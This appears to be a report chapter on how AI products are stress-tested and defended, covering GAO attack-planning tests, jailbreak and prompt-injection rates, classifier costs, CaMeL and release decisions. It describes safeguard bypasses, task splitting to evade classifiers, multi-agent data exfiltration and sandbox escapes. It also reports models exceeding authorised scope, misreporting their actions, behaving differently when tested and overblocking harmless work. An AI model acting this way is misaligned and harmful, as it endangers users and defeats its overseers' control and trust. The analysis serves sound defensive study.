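### Governments

Government testers don't sell models or protection for them. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the Trump administration expanded a programme that gives government scientists access to unreleased models for risk assessments, adding Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

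The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested public products in secret. In spring 2026, its staff tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks intended to cause mass casualties or economic damage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released publicly on 18 November, reports that all four products gave detailed, feasible plans. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

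Each product's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. GAO's testers then got around them with common techniques, and each product produced a plan in less than 12 hours. None of the information was new, but GAO says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

The main strength of this test is that it covered the whole product. A developer's test of the bare model can't show whether suspending an account would stop an attacker, because there is no account to suspend. In this test, the products detected that something was wrong, but suspension evidently didn't stop the testers from succeeding.

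The 12-hour figure is harder to interpret. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, among other things. The figure is also an upper limit for four cases, so a developer can't use it to estimate how long a typical attacker would need. To measure the effort, GAO or another agency would have to give several people the same task and record how many had succeeded after each hour. It would also need a group working without AI to measure how much time the chatbots saved.

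The test can't rank the products either. GAO called them Platforms A to D, and Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO randomly assigned each one to a single scenario. A product that produced a plan quickly may just have had an easier scenario. All four developers have also released newer models since the spring. Still, the result fits GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), which concluded that no generative AI system at the time was immune to misuse.

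### Have models become harder to break?

In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a contest with 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, compared with 2.8% in the tracker's unlabelled totals. The small drop could come from changes in the models, tasks and participants, all of which were different, or perhaps from a change in the definition of an attempt.

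The time needed to jailbreak a model is also a poor basis for comparison. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 skilled people could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day. GAO needed less than 12 hours in 2026, but the tasks and testers were different, so this doesn't mean jailbreaking took half the effort.

Tests that run the same attacks on an older and a newer model are better evidence. Every row of this table except the last covers planted instructions or similar attacks on agents. The last row gives the share of an assistant's messages that broke OpenAI's self-harm policy when a simulated user pressured it.

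| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attacks through search and function calls | GPT-5.1: 57.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 9.0% |
| FrontierBreach, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach, xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| FrontierBreach, Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% |
| FrontierBreach, Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
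| FrontierBreach, Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |
| OpenAI, self-harm conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 3.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol (August): 9.9% |

The evidence that OpenAI's models have improved is hard to dismiss. In OpenAI's own test of search and function calls, where lower scores are better, each successive model did better, with GPT-5.2 at 43.2% and GPT-5.4 at 30.3%. That test used known attacks, which OpenAI could have trained against. But PromptArmor, which used different attacks and has no reason to favor OpenAI, also found a large drop between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection.

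The gains don't seem to come mainly from the model refusing more requests. In its July article on GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the training left GPT-5.6's general abilities intact and did not make it refuse legitimate requests by default. This is the company's own assessment, and an outside test that included harmless requests as controls would be stronger evidence.

Among other developers' models, the change between the two Qwen models is within the margin of error, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than its predecessor by PromptArmor's margins. If those margins should be twice as wide, chance could just barely explain Kimi's decline.

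Jailbreak results have been less steady. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant as GPT-5.5, and called its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive". GPT-6 Sol and Luna then did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many tries the attacker had. But in November OpenAI saw resistance fall in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and made both models stricter about high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that the change only partly fixed the problem.

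The self-harm result is the most relevant to patients. In simulated conversations, the share of messages that broke the policy tripled compared with the model ChatGPT had used since June, but stayed below the 18.4% of the older GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, calls the increase statistically significant. OpenAI did not see an increase in bad answers when it tried the new model with real users. Both findings could be true, because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult.

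Two other changes could make models look more robust than they are. Fredrikson says that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A contest's attack success rate could therefore fall partly because fewer strong attackers take part. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test would do better in tests than in real use.

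Despite these doubts, the leading models have very probably become harder to hijack with planted instructions. But Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 on a contest that subjected 13 leading models to more than 272,000 indirect attacks, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

Newer models show much less sign of progress against attacks that contain no instruction. The code that Zhu and colleagues planted leaked the secret file about as often with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5 reportedly did worse than GPT-4o on invented medical details unless the prompt included a warning. Those models are older than the ones in the November tests, so finding out whether the improvement extends to false facts and planted code would require repeating both experiments on current models.

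## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences make jailbreaks and planted instructions much less likely to succeed, but few help against a customer who lies, such as a passenger who lies about a death in the family. Every defence also has drawbacks. It may turn away honest people, keep an agent from finishing its work, or use computing power and employees' time.

### Training the model

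In refusal training, a developer rewards a model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how well this works with the classifiers switched off. The tests covered requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded safely to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat app, it responded safely to 99.53% of the harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

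Written instructions therefore removed about nine in ten of the unsafe answers, but also led the model to refuse to help about one in 300 people with a legitimate question on a sensitive subject. Some of the answers classified as unsafe are debatable. In one, the model declined to name a dose for an injection, then explained how to inject more safely, which a drug-treatment worker might consider good advice.

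The system prompt made a bigger difference in long conversations. When a simulated user talked about suicide or self-harm, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations without the system prompt and 94% with it. The margins of error are 14 and 7 points, so the improvement is real, though its size is uncertain. A clinic that builds its own chatbot on this model has to write its own system prompt, and could end up much closer to 60%. Instructions can also help against false facts. The one-line warning, for example, made models less likely to elaborate on invented medical details.

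Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, and OpenAI's falling attack success rates suggest that training against planted instructions helps a good deal. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences rely on learned behaviour and offer no firm guarantee. MetaSecAlign, for example, failed almost completely against adaptive attacks.

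A third approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired. This is especially useful for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs one can leave out the filters. The drawback is that the model becomes less useful to security testers and toxicologists, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Removing the material also doesn't stop a model from obeying strangers, since forwarding a private file takes no dangerous knowledge. In FrontierBreach, attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded half the time.

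### Classifiers that check requests and answers

Training a classifier starts with a constitution, Anthropic's term for written rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic used such rules to generate many artificial examples, varied those examples, added a large pool of harmless text, and trained classifiers on the result. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain. The 2025 system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it.

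That system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also found that attackers could get around it by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it seemed innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question.

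Both tricks made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. Classifiers can reduce harm even when attackers get past them, because the methods that work also make the model's answers worse.

The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they cut the cost by checking traffic in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, which costs almost nothing to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can flag traffic on weak evidence because a flag only triggers a second check and never causes a refusal by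 itself.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost, compared with the first system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

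A jailbreak counted as serious if it worked on more than five of eight questions about weapons and produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

The last system clearly needs much less computing than the first. If the first still added about 23% to the computing used to run the model, the last would add less than 1%. The evidence that the last system is harder to jailbreak is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The search for a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions does favour the last system, because nobody found one in roughly 1,700 hours of trying, while testers found four against the first.

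The new design also accounts for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design, shown in the first row of the table, already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the low refusal rate doesn't carry over to broader subjects. Attackers can also get past a classifier by splitting a task into parts that look harmless. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working attack software from Fable 5.1, which has similar classifiers for cybersecurity, and never got it from that model alone. But in four sessions, its testers collected harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 and used a weaker model to complete the software. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided.

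### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only 99 of the 10,098 blocked requests, or about 1 in 100, would be attacks.

False alarms cause the same problem here as they do when a judge scores a test in which few attacks succeed. If an employee spent two minutes reviewing each request the classifier blocked, finding the 99 attacks would take about 337 hours. A company also can't fairly suspend every customer whose request is blocked.

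Reducing false alarms helps far more than raising the catch rate. If the classifier caught every attack, it would block just one more attack per million requests. If it wrongly blocked only 0.05% of legitimate requests, it would block about 500 of them instead of 9,999, and roughly one in six blocked requests would be an attack.

Developers sometimes accept false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then tends to unlock only requests in this range. A wider margin blocks more legitimate requests, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

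### The price of Claude Fable's safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they blocked. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

Users differ widely around that average. Someone planning a holiday might never trigger the safeguards, but a biology student would have triggered them constantly, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell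 from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers counted refusals as wrong answers.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to spell out more permitted uses, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic expected the change to help people asking about symptoms or laboratory results, and health workers with clinical tasks. Researchers in virology, toxicology and drug development still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. In cybersecurity, a classifier that Anthropic added before re-releasing the model in July flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

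Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so comparing them shows more directly how much safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, so the classifier was apparently reacting to work unrelated to cyberattacks.

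The gap of 5.1 points is about twice its standard error, so chance may account for part of it. Anthropic's wording implies that it has since improved the safeguards, so the gap may now be smaller. But a company that chose Fable 5.1 because of Mythos 5.1's score would have got worse results than it expected.

Defences can also reduce privacy. Anthropic requires business customers of its most powerful models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It says it won't train models on this data and will delete it afterwards in almost all cases. A hospital that isn't allowed to store patient records with an outside company could find this a bigger obstacle than an occasional refusal.

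### When a blocked request goes to a weaker model

Answering with an older model is better for users than refusing, but it can expose them to a different attack. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios with planted instructions, giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time. The cybersecurity classifier had sent 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model.

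Gray Swan then used a stronger attacker, which succeeded 56.87% of the time. Again, all the successes came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in this test and never followed the planted instruction.

A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the model had thus left them with one that strangers could hijack more easily. Fable 5.1 may be slightly less robust than the zeros indicate, because the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and those may have contained weaker attacks. In another Gray Swan test, which used less specialised attacks, switching to the older model did not change the success rate.

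Anthropic also has probes that look for planted instructions in tool results. In the tests with the stronger attacker, they reduced the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. The probes would therefore help much more against an attacker who gets one try than against one who gets 200. Their effect also depended on the model. They cut the rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Sonnet 5.

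### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed so that even if planted text fools a model, that model can't choose what the agent does. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines two separate models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023, with labels that follow each piece of data.

Suppose an employee at the airline tells an agent, "Answer the latest email with the status of the booking it asks about." The email contains a booking number and a planted order to send the passenger list to an outside address. CaMeL would handle it like this:

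1. A planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the booking number, looks up the booking and sends the status to the person who wrote.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the booking number. This model has no tools. If the planted order fools it, the worst it can do is return the wrong text where the booking number should be.
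4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Only the passenger on a booking may read that booking's status.
5. Before sending the reply, the software checks the labels. If the email gave someone else's booking number, the sender isn't allowed to read the result, and the software stops the reply.

The passenger list stays safe because the program has no step that sends it. The labels deal with a subtler attack, in which the program runs as planned but with the wrong data. Isolating the agent from the rest of the computer would not be enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an isolated agent is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible message.

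CaMeL doesn't check whether the email is true. If the program pays a refund when the writer reports a bereavement, a false report will trigger the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the untrusted text selects one of the paths already in the program. CaMeL also treats the original request as trusted, so it offers no protection if that request is harmful.

### Several agents working together

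Companies increasingly use one agent to assign work to others, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not stop an attack from passing between them. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted order. A coordinating agent then included the summary in its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated these instructions as a request from its user, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

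The proposed solution, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The software blocks any instruction that contains something a tool returned. The third agent's planning model would then receive only an order to send the attached content to Julie, not the content itself.

The researchers tested five models on 949 attacks each, using a version of AgentDojo that they adapted for several agents.

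| Protection | Attack success rate, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745. These all used the gap between agents, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them.

On AssetOpsBench, a separate test of industrial maintenance work, Multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of almost 25 percentage points compared with no protection. Individual CaMeL lowered it by 21.6 points, and Multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the total drop with Multi-CaMeL was about 14 points.

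Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If a customer's email contains questions about two bookings, an ordinary agent can look up both, but an agent with CaMeL can do so only if its program allowed for that. Stronger models lose less performance, presumably because they plan for more possibilities.

Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on the attacks a company expects. The fixed attacks in this test never worked on GPT-5.5, even without protection, and worked on Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time, so a company worried only about these would give up a lot for very little. But Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 86.87% of its attempts against Fable 5 in coding work, including those that went to the older model. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. For an agent that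 moves money or handles medical records, that protection may well be worth losing 14 points, especially if employees can finish the tasks it fails.

The software has to work as designed, though. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current version can miss some cases where untrusted data affects a value without being copied into it. They also ran their tests without any rules about who may read what, so the results don't show how well the label checks work or how many legitimate actions they would block.

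### Limiting what an agent can do

The remaining defences restrict the agent's actions, even if the model has been misled. Under the principle of least privilege, a company gives an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about luggage, for example, does not need permission to issue refunds. A sandbox applies the same idea to a computer by running the agent in an area isolated from other files and networks.

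Capable models sometimes find flaws in sandboxes. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used one to read files beyond the sandbox, an incident that Anthropic rated as low in severity. In Anthropic's own tests, a model with a tool for opening web pages could run its own code outside the sandbox by sending the code through public websites. Anthropic fixed this by letting the tool open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, but the restriction also stops an agent from opening a legitimate page whose address it has worked out for itself.

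Fixed checks in ordinary code are the strongest defence against lies, as long as a reliable record exists. Before paying a refund, the airline's payment software can look up the fare, the amount paid and any earlier refunds, and reject a payment that breaks the rules. Before a new prescription goes through, a hospital's software can compare it with the original and with the patient's allergies. This comparison would catch the doubled dose in the earlier referral example.

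In the tau-break tests, the shop's agent had a tool for verifying customers' identity, and the most elaborate attacker succeeded in only 3 of 120 attempts against GPT-4o. In tests by Ma and colleagues, three defences that limit an agent's actions also withstood adaptive attacks. However, somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and unusual but valid cases are delayed. For example, a passenger whose father really has died may have to wait days for an employee to check the death certificate.

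Requiring a person's approval gives less protection than it seems to. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. One possible reason, suggested by the base-rate example, is that nearly everything people are asked to approve is harmless. A company will probably get more careful decisions if it asks employees to approve only large refunds or changes to medication. The employee should also see the original record, not just the agent's summary.

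Combining defences helps most when they fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier worked so well together because their mistakes were less similar than those of two separate classifiers. In a browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none did with auto mode, which checks both incoming text and outgoing actions. Those attacks were written against an older model, so a new attacker might still get through.

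In the table, "partly" means that a defence works in some cases or only limits the damage.

| Defence | Jailbreak | Planted order | User's lie | False fact in a record | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Partly | No | No | Harm that looks like a normal request |
| Instructions and warnings in the prompt | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Plausible falsehoods |
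| Ranking instructions by source | Partly | Yes | No | No | Lies, and some adaptive attacks |
| Removing dangerous training data | Partly | No | No | No | Misuse of what the model still knows |
| Classifiers and probes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Tasks split into harmless parts, and persistent attackers |
| CaMeL | No | Yes | No | Partly | False claims that the program acts on |
| Least privilege and sandboxes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Misuse of the access the agent needs |
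| Fixed checks in code | Partly | Partly | Yes, if a record can settle it | Yes, if the check uses another record | Claims that no reliable record can confirm |
| Human approval | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Careless approval, or false information shown to the reviewer |

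## Why does public release depend on the defences holding?

A failed test keeps a product off the market only if somebody acts on it. The developer may have set a threshold in advance, a government may step in, or the developer may hold the product back because it expects to pay for any harm. For the most capable models, the decision to release now depends heavily on the safeguards, because developers consider these models too dangerous to sell to everyone without safeguards.

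### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds that determine how strong a model's defences have to be. If a model reaches the High level in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI won't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

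GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company could not yet rule out that the model had reached this level, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections.

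The threshold therefore only delayed the release. Deciding when a risk is low enough takes judgement, and the company making that judgement also wants to sell the model.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced a similar decision with Claude Fable 5. In April 2026 it had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies that defend important software. It hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, it announced that the safeguards were strong enough. It released Fable 5 to the public with strict classifiers, and gave vetted users Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed.

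Before the launch, outsiders paid to find flaws spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One testing partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and it complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

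| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak | Amazon |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter imposing export controls reaches Anthropic | US Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline for all users | Anthropic |
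| 26 June | Some US organisations may use Mythos 5 again | US government |
| 30 June | The export controls end | US Commerce Department |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | Anthropic |

The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic earlier that day to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

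The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on 12 June in which the administration failed to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. A source close to the company says it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. All of these sources are anonymous, and each had an interest in how the story was told.

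They also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

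Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the right comparison because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had the strongest interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted it. The result covers only what was in Amazon's report, and someone who spent longer on the same technique might have got something more dangerous.

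The jailbreak was probably not the government's only reason for acting, so a better test score might not have prevented the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models. The order's legal basis was uncertain too. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

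Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it works in over 99% of cases, but that is little guide to how it will handle the next attack. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they also thought this of the old safeguards, the new classifier can't have changed their opinion much.

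If Anthropic is right that Amazon's technique exposed only routine defensive work, the new classifier guards against something harmless, and its extra false alarms deprive programmers of some useful help.

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, but it was simple, so it might score high on the last two. The June proposal did not include a formula for combining the scores, and in a case like this the formula could determine whether a model stays on sale.

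### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

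Neither problem requires an attacker. An agent that goes beyond its task and then misreports its actions can harm an honest user, and a classifier for malicious requests would have nothing to block.

OpenAI found these faults before any customer depended on the model, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. Finding a fault early causes much less trouble for everyone. But outsiders can't attack a model they don't have, so the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the results.

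The predecessor was also a fairly low standard for comparison. The journalist Jasper Jackson, in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), points to findings that the UK AI Security Institute released the same day about GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, that model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

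An agent can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, so withholding a model from release doesn't remove all the risk. Jackson cites repeated incidents in which OpenAI's agents targeted outside organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it still had to fix the faults.

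### Selling one model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that developers have options between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it to themselves. Anthropic can also remove safeguards by subject. For example, it planned to let some biologists use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before its paying customers, and kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

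Having two versions lets a hospital's security team get help that a criminal should not have. But the arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards. A universal jailbreak for cybersecurity would give anyone with a Fable 5 account roughly what the vetted users have. A narrow jailbreak would give them far less, which is why the argument over Amazon's report mattered so much.

Vetting can go wrong as well. Herrera and Nolan report that the US government approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. Testing the safeguards on Fable 5 could not have revealed this problem, because these customers didn't need a jailbreak.

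### When a company has to answer for its chatbot

Companies that use assistants also have to consider what happens if one misleads a customer. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. According to PYMNTS, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim.

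In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

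Moffatt asked the chatbot an honest question and relied on the answer. A passenger who invented a death to get the same promise would have trouble showing that the airline had misled her. The ruling is more relevant when the attacker is a third party. If the travel agency's false note caused the airline's agent to mislead an honest passenger, that passenger could make much the same argument as Moffatt.

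Decisions by this tribunal don't bind other courts, and later rulings have been mixed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a false statement ChatGPT had made about him. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled against him in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. A warning may protect the maker of a general-purpose chatbot better than it protects an airline, whose customers expect it to know its own fares.

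The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her lawsuit over her son's suicide against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The judge allowed some claims to treat the app as a product that could be defective. The ruling did not decide whether the company was at fault, but it suggests that a developer's safety testing could become evidence in such a case.

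California has gone further with a law that, since January 2026, has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument would presumably fail under that law too.

### Legal duties to test

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires anyone offering a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models, to carry out and document adversarial testing, which means attacking their own model. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce it began in August 2026.

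Article 15 also requires products that the law classifies as high-risk to be accurate, robust and able to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. This category includes emergency triage systems and the AI in many medical devices, but would not normally include an airline's refund agent or a coding assistant. Under the original law, these requirements were to apply from August 2026 for most listed uses and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical device on sale in 2026 has had to meet these requirements.

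OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit both the code of practice under the EU law and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Californian act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model.

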